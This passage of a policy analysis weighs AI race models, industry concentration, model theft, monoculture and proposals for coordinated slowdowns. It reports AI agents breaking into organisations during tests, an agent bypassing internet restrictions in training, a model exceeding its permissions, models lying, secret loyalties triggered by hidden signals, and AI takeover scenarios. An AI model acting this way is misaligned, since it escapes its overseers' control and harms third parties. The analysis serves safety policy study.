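| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column. In the last column, it rises only because a larger group is more likely to contain two teams that are nearly equal in capability. But extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team that cut corners is then less likely to win.

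Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because teams that know they are level have the most reason to cut corners. By this logic, public rankings that show three companies within a few points of each other are dangerous, although later models contradict this finding.

### The gap and the number of racers

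In the formula Δ ÷ *e*, a lead is time available for caution. Capability and safety have the same units in the model, so one way to measure the gap is to divide the lead in months by the number of months a developer would save by dropping every precaution. Nobody has measured that saving. If it were six months, OpenAI's September lead of about 1.6 months would be a gap of 0.27. With enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would be 0.53 and the chance of a disaster 47 percent. If dropping all precautions saved a year, the chance would be 73 percent, and if it saved three months, the lead would be long enough for the leader to be completely safe. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that speeding up safety work could help as much as lengthening the lead.

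An acquisition limit can change both the capability gap and the number of racers. Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.80, a second company has 0.60 and a start-up has 0.40. The start-up's staff would add 0.10 to the capability of whichever company bought it. Everyone knows these numbers, and enmity is 0.5.

| What happens to the start-up | Leader | Runner-up | Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of a disaster |
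|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader buys it | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Nobody buys it, and it stays small | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| The second company buys it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Nobody buys it, and it grows to 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90% |

Blocking the leader from buying the start-up raises the risk from 40 percent to at least 60 percent. Blocking the second company from buying it widens the leader's advantage, which lowers the risk from 80 percent to 60 percent if the start-up stays small. But the start-up remains as an extra racer, and if it grows into the new runner-up, the risk rises to 90 percent. In this example, blocking the second company's purchase reduces the risk on average if the start-up has less than a two-in-three chance of becoming the runner-up.

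An authority applying this to Alphabet would have to know whether Alphabet was the leader or a follower. Google had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October 2026 and was third three weeks later. A merger review can take longer than that, and the effects of an acquisition last for years, so the authority would be guessing at Alphabet's future position.

### What changes when the assumptions change

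The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other, and a follower never causes a disaster because it never wins. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) drop both assumptions in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about two states racing for a dangerous military technology. In each period a state can deploy what it has, or wait until it understands the technology better. Either state can cause a disaster that harms both.

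A follower waits if it is so far behind that it has little chance of winning even by skimping on safety, or if it wouldn't much mind losing. In those cases a wide gap is safer than a narrow one, as in the earlier model. But a capable follower that badly wants to stop the leader will gamble on an unsafe version. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can compete without gambling. In a bitter rivalry, a strong competitor is therefore most dangerous when it is slightly behind. This probably applies better to hostile governments than to companies, because many of a company's investors and staff would do well enough if it came second.

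*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that rivalry affects people's safety decisions. Participants in a game chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous choice. But the players were not running companies, and they did not face the risk of lawsuits or of employees resigning in protest.

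Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) looked at the price of compute in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Safety depends on the compute spent on it, *X*ₛ, and on the compute spent on performance, *X*ₚ:

safety ∝ *X*ₛ^α × *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

α is how strongly safety responds to compute, β is how strongly performance does, and θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more capable. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or 0.84, so cheaper chips reduce safety. With θ at 0.5 instead, the same doubling multiplies safety by 1.19. If developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α ÷ β.

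The same model is relevant to deals like Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, in which a supplier may give one developer compute on better terms than others get. A small discount for one developer can reduce safety. As the discount grows, a disaster eventually becomes very unlikely, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can spend its cheap compute on precautions. Helping the follower catch up tends to backfire if θ is high, since developers that are nearly level cut corners. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse, though it usually helps if the difference is large. Anyone who would favour Anthropic over Alphabet on safety grounds would therefore need to show that Anthropic is much more safety-conscious.

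### When developers can wait for each other

All this makes mutual restraint look nearly hopeless. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because the two firms in their model can speed up or pause at any time and can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows as the firm gets further ahead.

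Whether the two firms race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. They always race if the danger is low but not if it is high, even though both care only about profit. When the danger is high, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe point, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. So firms in a close race can be cautious if both believe they would lose everything in a disaster.

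Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a team that knows a rival's capability learns only how hard it must race. When firms can respond to each other, they can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is holding back. This is more realistic, since real developers make many decisions over many years, so the case for keeping capabilities secret looks weak. Jensen and colleagues cite related work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, though not in extremely rivalrous races.

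Gan (2026) puts numbers on the effect of adding developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, but each lab takes account only of its own share of the danger. It will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

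*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

In this formula, *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning first place, and π is the prize for first place as a share of the industry's value. With three labs, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that bound every lab and maximised their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough to justify a delay.

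In the main version of the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Under the common rule, it is 6 percent. Gan took the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI really is. The comparison between two labs and three is more interesting, and it suggests that fewer developers would be safer. But all the labs in the model are equally advanced, so the model can't show what happens when a merger also lengthens the leading lab's lead.

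The effect of a merger also depends on whether it changes the total amount of compute. In Gan's model, each lab has its own compute, so a new lab adds chips to the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed amount of resources among the firms. They still find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. While chips are scarce, their assumption may be more accurate for a start-up that a merger authority keeps independent, because other firms can't have the chips it buys.

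Two of the models show how competition can undermine safety measures that don't restrain the race itself. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute cuts the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing harder. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can even increase the overall risk, because competitors become more willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back.

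Nearly all of these results depend on a valuable prize for being first. A Lawfare commentary objects that AI development has no finish line, that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. The rapid changes at the top of the rankings fit this view. In the Armstrong model, a smaller prize has the same effect as less enmity. With a gap of 0.1, cutting *e* from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. In Gan's model, too, labs that shared every finding at once would have no lead to win, so they would slow to the common rule's pace. But developers' behaviour depends more on what they believe the prize is worth than on its actual value. A company that expects AI to start improving itself may think that this race, unlike earlier ones, has a winner.

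### Rivals that compete on safety

The models assume that safety work slows companies down and attracts no customers. Yet a business that lets an AI agent into its computers wants one that won't delete its files or leak its data, and it can switch to another supplier if the agent does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident. It makes an exception for catastrophes, arguing that the leading companies neglect them, and cites reports that these companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities.

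The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties or that are delayed and hard to trace. A single developer could at least test for longer without losing customers to a less careful rival. Vipra and Korinek accept that concentration may lead producers to give more weight to accidents and misuse. But a single developer would also have less to fear from dissatisfied customers, so Vipra and Korinek want regulators to set quality standards for it.

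Rivalry also helps expose failures. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Few organisations outside the leading developers have the skill to do this well, and a sole developer would have no equal to check its work. A researcher worried about safety would also have no other frontier laboratory to move to. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety.

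Companies sometimes copy each other's precautions too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the promise, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is the best recent example of competition improving safety, though letting evaluators in delays a company much less than stopping a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures like these work in the long term.

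Rivalry can even make a company slower to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may wait to learn from a competitor's mistakes, although a first-mover advantage encourages them to release sooner. Waiting to learn makes more sense for ordinary faults than for a catastrophe, which might leave nobody able to use the lesson.

Competition protects the public better when the faults that customers notice are also the ones that could lead to disaster. Customers dislike an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and the same fault is a warning sign that developers may struggle to control it. But customers may be entirely satisfied with a model that gives good advice on making a virus, so competition may put little pressure on its developer to fix the problem.

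### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its rivals kept going.

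The new policy is close to the Armstrong formula, in which the leader's caution depends on its lead over the next competitor. Kaplan's reason is partly right according to Gan's model. When one of three labs nearly stops its research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what a rule for all the labs would achieve.

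The condition may rarely be met. If a significant lead means staying at the top of Epoch's index for three months, only two models have ever had one, and both were OpenAI's. Anthropic also has to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models, and it can nearly always find a reason to think they are close. A company that may pause only when it is well ahead can also argue that racing to get there serves safety, and its rivals could make the same argument.

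Policies that change which company leads can therefore directly affect safety. A court order that held back Google and OpenAI could put Anthropic in a position where its own policy called for a pause. Cutting Anthropic off from some of Google's chips would make such a pause less likely. Both effects depend on Anthropic following its policy, which it has already rewritten once.

### The pauses of 2026

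Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work, although neither had a lead of even two months.

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its *reinforcement learning* for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and the paused part was meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

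In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping the evaluations prevented more accidents but also removed a source of information about what the models could do.

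In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that more safeguards were in place.

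On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release.

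A close race did not prevent all caution. The Armstrong model, in which a leader barely ahead of its rivals takes almost no precautions, is too pessimistic about these cases. Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which restraint becomes rational when the danger is high enough, fits better. The break-ins may have persuaded both companies that continuing was more dangerous than they had thought. The companies also had to consider customers and governments. Businesses would hardly want an agent that exceeded its permissions, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone.

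The pauses were short, though, and it isn't clear how far they set the companies back. Two weeks of progress amounts to a little over half a point on Epoch's index, about a quarter of OpenAI's lead in September. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it allowed its largest run to go ahead, and went to the top of the index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it announced its own pause.

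Rivals probably gained something from the shelved release. Google and then Anthropic took first place on the Artificial Analysis index before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and a seven-week delay is as long as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September. But first place normally changes hands about every seven weeks, so OpenAI might have lost it anyway.

The gain was also brief. OpenAI drew level with Anthropic on Epoch's index with its November model, and the rapid growth of Codex suggests that OpenAI's customers had not left. If other developers expect to recover as quickly, the fear of falling behind is a weaker reason to skip a short pause than they often suggest. This reasoning does not extend to a six-month pause, which would set a company back by several times the usual lead.

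Google made four releases in seven weeks, with no sign that it slowed down because OpenAI had. This is only weak evidence against Gan's prediction that rivals respond to restraint, because a company can release finished models quickly while it slows its research. The pauses also began after something had visibly gone wrong but before a catastrophe, which gives some reason to expect developers to react to warnings. It gives much less reason to expect them to stop for a danger that comes without warning. A longer lead, or an agreement between the leading companies, may matter more in that case.

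## How concentration affects power, security and resilience

A country with only one frontier developer would have no domestic AI race, which would make it safer under most of the models in the previous section. But those models don't cover what the developer might do with its position, who might steal its AI system, or what would happen if everyone relied on that system and it failed.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers the first two problems in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if the United States merged all its AGI developers or shut down all but the leading one. Either would create a *single project*, in which one organisation does all frontier development in a country or alliance. They find it very unclear whether this would be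 good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate too much power.

People often confuse a single project with two other kinds of concentration:

| Arrangement | Who decides how fast to go | Main outside checks | What could fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | Its managers and board | Governments, customers, smaller rivals | Everyone who uses its models |
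| One government project | Officials, probably with a contractor | Courts, the legislature, perhaps allied countries | Everyone who depends on the project |
| Several companies with a shared supplier or investor | Each company, as far as its supplies allow | The other companies, if they are independent enough | Every company that needs the same chips, cloud or money |

Alphabet could end up in any of these rows. It would be a dominant company if Gemini drove out its rivals, and part of a government project if Congress merged DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is already a shared supplier and investor, since it rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it. A merger authority might prevent Alphabet from becoming dominant, but it could hardly stop Congress from merging the labs. Adding independent developers would not end the industry's dependence on TSMC for chips.

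### Racing with China

A single project would end the race between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete with each other. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict.

The case for centralising is that it could lengthen the American lead. If the American developers pooled their compute, they could reach a dangerous stage earlier and have time to pause there before China caught up. By the rough formula used earlier, the combined compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI at the end of 2025 was worth about six months more progress than OpenAI's compute alone.

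But China could merge its developers too. If it had four equal developers (an invented number), merging them would give it a fourfold increase in compute. That would gain it six and a half months, and the American lead would be no longer than before. Davidson and Hadshar add that China might try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if the American government had set up the project to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend politically.

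A single project might also be slower than competing companies, and readers of the analysis disagreed about the precedents. One argued that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, sped up research only because no other Western group was working on a bomb. That overlooks an earlier British programme, but AI is clearly different, since several rich companies are already working on it. The same reader thought that fusion research slowed down after supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money. Another replied that fusion lacked good enough magnets and electronics, and that this difficulty may have caused the centralisation. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy.

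Being slow could make a single project safer, but Davidson and Hadshar reply that bureaucracy also makes people less competent, including at reducing the risks. Being able to stop deliberately would be more valuable than being slow. If a single project saw signs that its model was deceiving its testers, it could investigate for months without losing ground to another American company. This is probably the best safety argument for a single project, but it depends on the project's leaders wanting to stop and not thinking that China is about to overtake them.

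### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and technicians have to operate the networks. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the press. AI that could do their jobs would weaken this check, because the people who controlled it would need fewer others to cooperate.

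The head of a company or government might openly order AI systems to plan a takeover, break into computers and operate weapons. A subtler method is to give a model a *secret loyalty*, a hidden bias towards the interests of its developer or a small group. The model could give slightly slanted advice for years, or behave normally until it received a secret signal. If armies and ministries had adopted the model by then, it could help the plotters from inside those institutions.

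Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would make all this easier. No other Western organisation would have AI good enough to resist it, and fewer outside experts would have the skill to find a secret loyalty. The project would also probably work more closely with the government, because it would get more of the president's attention than one of several projects would. Without strong rivals, it wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep its customers, so it could keep those models to itself. One reader objected that a monopolist would want to sell its models at very high prices, but it could do that with its second-best models and still use the best one to stay ahead.

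Rival developers therefore act as a check, mainly by giving other people access to AI of similar quality. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would be in a much stronger position if they could buy a model about as good as the plotters' model. Rivals can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, though outside testing might easily miss a loyalty that only a secret signal activates. Rivals provide no check if they cooperate in seizing power or all depend on the same owner. Davidson and Hadshar concede that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the internal controls that would catch a secret loyalty.

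Competition between AI developers makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it can make it easier for a government to do so. When Anthropic refused to allow certain uses of Claude, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. A government with many suppliers can look for the one that objects least. A sole private developer would be harder to replace, so its refusal would constrain the government more. A government-run project, however, might not be able to refuse at all.

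A coup attempt could also help the AI itself take over. Plotters who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had seized for the plotters.

Designers of a single project could try to limit its power. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many companies sell access to its models, making its abilities public, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. They doubt that such rules would hold, because a government can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers to rivals.

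Nobody has seen a coup of this kind, so its probability is a matter of judgment, as is the probability of an AI takeover. Davidson and Hadshar put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their readers would put it. Suppose that a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks a takeover is 10 percent likely should oppose the project, because it would remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 5. If they thought a takeover was 50 percent likely, they should support it, because it would remove 10. Both effects are invented, but they show how people can agree about a single project's effects and still disagree about whether to create one.

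### Theft of models

Anyone who steals a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The thief could be a terrorist group that wants help with a weapon or a government that wants to catch up. Fewer developers would mean fewer security systems to attack, and the government could probably protect a single project better than it could protect several companies.

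One reader of the analysis gave a simple example. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three developers, the attacker has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33 percent. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is

1 − 0.67³ = 70 percent.

For three developers to be as secure as one, each would have to reduce the attacker's chance to about 21 percent.

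This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all three projects used the same security software with the same flaws, an attack that worked on one would tend to work on the others. In the extreme case, the chance of losing at least one model would be 33 percent, lower than with a single project, but one flaw would then expose every model at once. The reader also thought developers would differ in how much they cared about security, which would give attackers an easy target. With the three leading companies only weeks apart, a thief would lose little by taking the third-best model.

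Davidson and Hadshar reply that security only needs to be good enough, even if a single project would have better security. One of them expects that the American government could bring two to five projects up to security level 4, and maybe level 5, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Those levels are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Davidson and Hadshar offer no detailed evidence for this forecast and say they are not security experts. If they are right, the government could secure the companies without merging them.

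They also think a single project would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Another reader objected that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so a fair comparison should hold ability constant. They reply that China would learn from the merger itself how important the United States thought AGI was. That seems plausible if the government announced a project to beat China, but less so if it presented the project as a way to make AI safe.

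Merging AI companies might not reduce the number of people who could be bribed. If a government replaced three companies of 100 employees each with a single project of 1,000, the number of potential spies would rise from 300 to 1,000. Companies that rent compute also depend on the security of their data centre suppliers, which makes potential spies harder to count.

### One bad developer or one good one

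Another reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. More developers would make more draws, and a single dangerous AI might be enough for a catastrophe. Davidson and Hadshar answer that more developers would also make more attempts to build a safe one.

If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of making its AI safe, a single developer has a 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous one. With three developers, the chance that at least one AI is dangerous is 27 percent, but the chance that all three are is 0.1 percent. So three developers are worse if one dangerous AI can do irreparable harm, and better if a safe AI can contain a dangerous one. One reader expected attack to be easier than defence, partly because people are easy to kill and to threaten. Davidson and Hadshar think attack might become easier with very advanced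 AI but probably isn't yet.

One of them argued that a single careful developer could change the whole industry in the meantime. It might find and share a reliable way to make AI safe, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, or show that safe practices can be profitable. The reader gave these a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of making a real difference if they happened, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. A company would give up less by publishing evidence of a danger, because it can do so without revealing how it trains its models.

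The reader later pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including him, had switched to them because they were more capable. The author agreed that this was a bad sign for competition on safety, and had also become more worried about racing. He still thought having two projects was probably better than having one, but probably also better than having six.

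That is a reasonable compromise, because having a few developers brings much of the benefit of having only one. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and they can examine three companies more thoroughly than ten. An agreement to slow down requires each pair of developers to trust each other, and there are three pairs among three developers but fifteen among six. A government that wanted an emergency halt would also have fewer people to persuade. Merging six developers into three would bring most of these benefits and still leave each with two rivals.

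### When many users depend on a few models

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the language model access that businesses bought for their own software in late 2025. If one model has a serious flaw, every business that uses it may make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose each AI model has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If every bank uses the same one, there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail together. If the banks are split equally among three models that fail independently, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least a third of them fail, but only a one-in-a-million chance that all of them do. The average number of failing banks is the same, but a financial system can survive losing a third of its banks for a day much more easily than losing all of them.

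*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible risk to the financial system. Britain has a regime for supervising outside companies that banks can't easily do without, and according to the paper, it will probably cover major AI and cloud providers. Supervision could make these providers less likely to fail, but banks would depend on them just as much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on how to predict or prevent failures of this kind.

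The problem is called *monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Using the best available model can be sensible for each company but harmful overall, because everyone then makes the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalizing this in 2021. They showed that several independent but less accurate judges can produce better results for society than one accurate system that everyone shares.

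Having more developers helps only if their models make different mistakes, and the evidence suggests they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

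Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When all the employers used the same model, 75 percent of the applicants got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure fell to about 20 percent, still far above the 0.3 percent expected if each employer had independently picked applicants at random. Some of the applicants rejected by every employer may have been unsuitable, though, in which case rejecting them was correct.

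The same difficulty affects the multiple-choice results, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would agree on them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the apparent excess of agreement can almost vanish, depending on how the analyst expects independent models to behave and which models and questions are included, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. But when two models make the same error, someone who relies on both can't use one to catch the other's mistake, whether the cause is similar training or a hard question.

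Having one model check another is a common safety measure, but it works less well when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models that were less accurate, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Distillation probably makes the problem worse, since a model that learns from another's answers can learn its mistakes too.

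A competition authority can't assume that another developer adds an independent safeguard. If DeepMind had stayed outside Google, it might have trained its models differently, but a company that imitates OpenAI would add little protection. If three developers each have a 90 percent chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. But if they all use the same flawed safety method, that chance is much closer to 10 percent.

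### Proposals for national and international projects

Davidson and Hadshar don't think centralisation is inevitable. Training costs may force some companies out, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two developers could split the revenue and still make a profit. The government could also work closely with private companies through defence contracts. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, it could make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much *effective compute* (which counts better methods as well as more chips) as its best one. By the rough formula used earlier, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to a lead of about 11 months, so this rule would matter only if the lead became much longer than it is now.

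If a government did centralise, Davidson and Hadshar suggest a project that only trains the basic models and tests their safety. More than five private companies would then adapt and sell the models. This would remove the domestic race to train larger models while leaving customers a choice of supplier. But every supplier would depend on the project, so the companies would be a much weaker check on it than independent developers would be. Any hidden flaw in a basic model could also reach all their customers.

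Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which several countries set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, ten times California's threshold. This monopoly would let the project slow down for a few months when progress became dangerous, without leaving any one country in full control.

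Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent, with the remaining 23 percent for sale. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision if they all agreed.

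The voting rules may have a loophole. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23 percent and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone too. The proposal's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

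Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to a switch that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part. It could use *secret sharing*, a method of dividing a key so that a chosen number of holders can reconstruct it but any smaller group learns nothing about it. To require five holders, for example, the project would hide the key in a fourth-degree polynomial and give each founder one point on the curve, since it takes five points to determine the curve. Secret sharing protects stored weights better than a running model, because computers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

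Forethought argues that the United States might accept such limits in return for money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The author is now less sure that the project is a good idea, because AI-driven research may speed up progress less than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may make AI safe enough. Including China from the start would deal with the international race more directly, since American regulation can't bind Chinese developers. But Davidson and Hadshar think the two countries are very unlikely to agree, and either could pass what it learned to a secret project of its own.

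Calls for simple nationalisation have become more common in the United States. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes government control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it might be better if AGI were built as a government project, but that this seemed unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

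Other proposals would make the government a shareholder in several rivals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. OpenAI has reportedly suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company, and other developers might do the same.

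A 5 percent stake would give the government little control over the companies, though the government would profit when they competed less. Sanders's plan would give it much more control. The companies would keep their own staff and models, so some of the benefits of diversity would remain. But the government, as a shareholder in all of them, could press them to slow down at the same time, and a president who wanted to misuse AI could similarly pressure every developer that might otherwise have resisted.

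## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Merging AI developers is one way to make them race less, but they could also stay separate and agree on how fast to go. In Gan's model, a common rule for three labs lowers the risk of a catastrophe far more than reducing their number to two. Unlike a merger into a single project, an agreement would also leave several developers to test each other's models and resist a seizure of power.

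Competition law's limits on agreements between rivals don't apply within a single company. Google could therefore slow down both DeepMind and Google Brain whenever it liked, but two independent companies that agreed to slow down could end up in court. If the law forbids all such agreements, companies that want to slow down together have a reason to merge, and people worried about safety have a reason to let them.

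### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known proposal for an agreement to slow down on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He feared a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

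Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each developer gives a team of outside testers, such as the research organisation METR, much the same access as its own employees have. The testers check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress.
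3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

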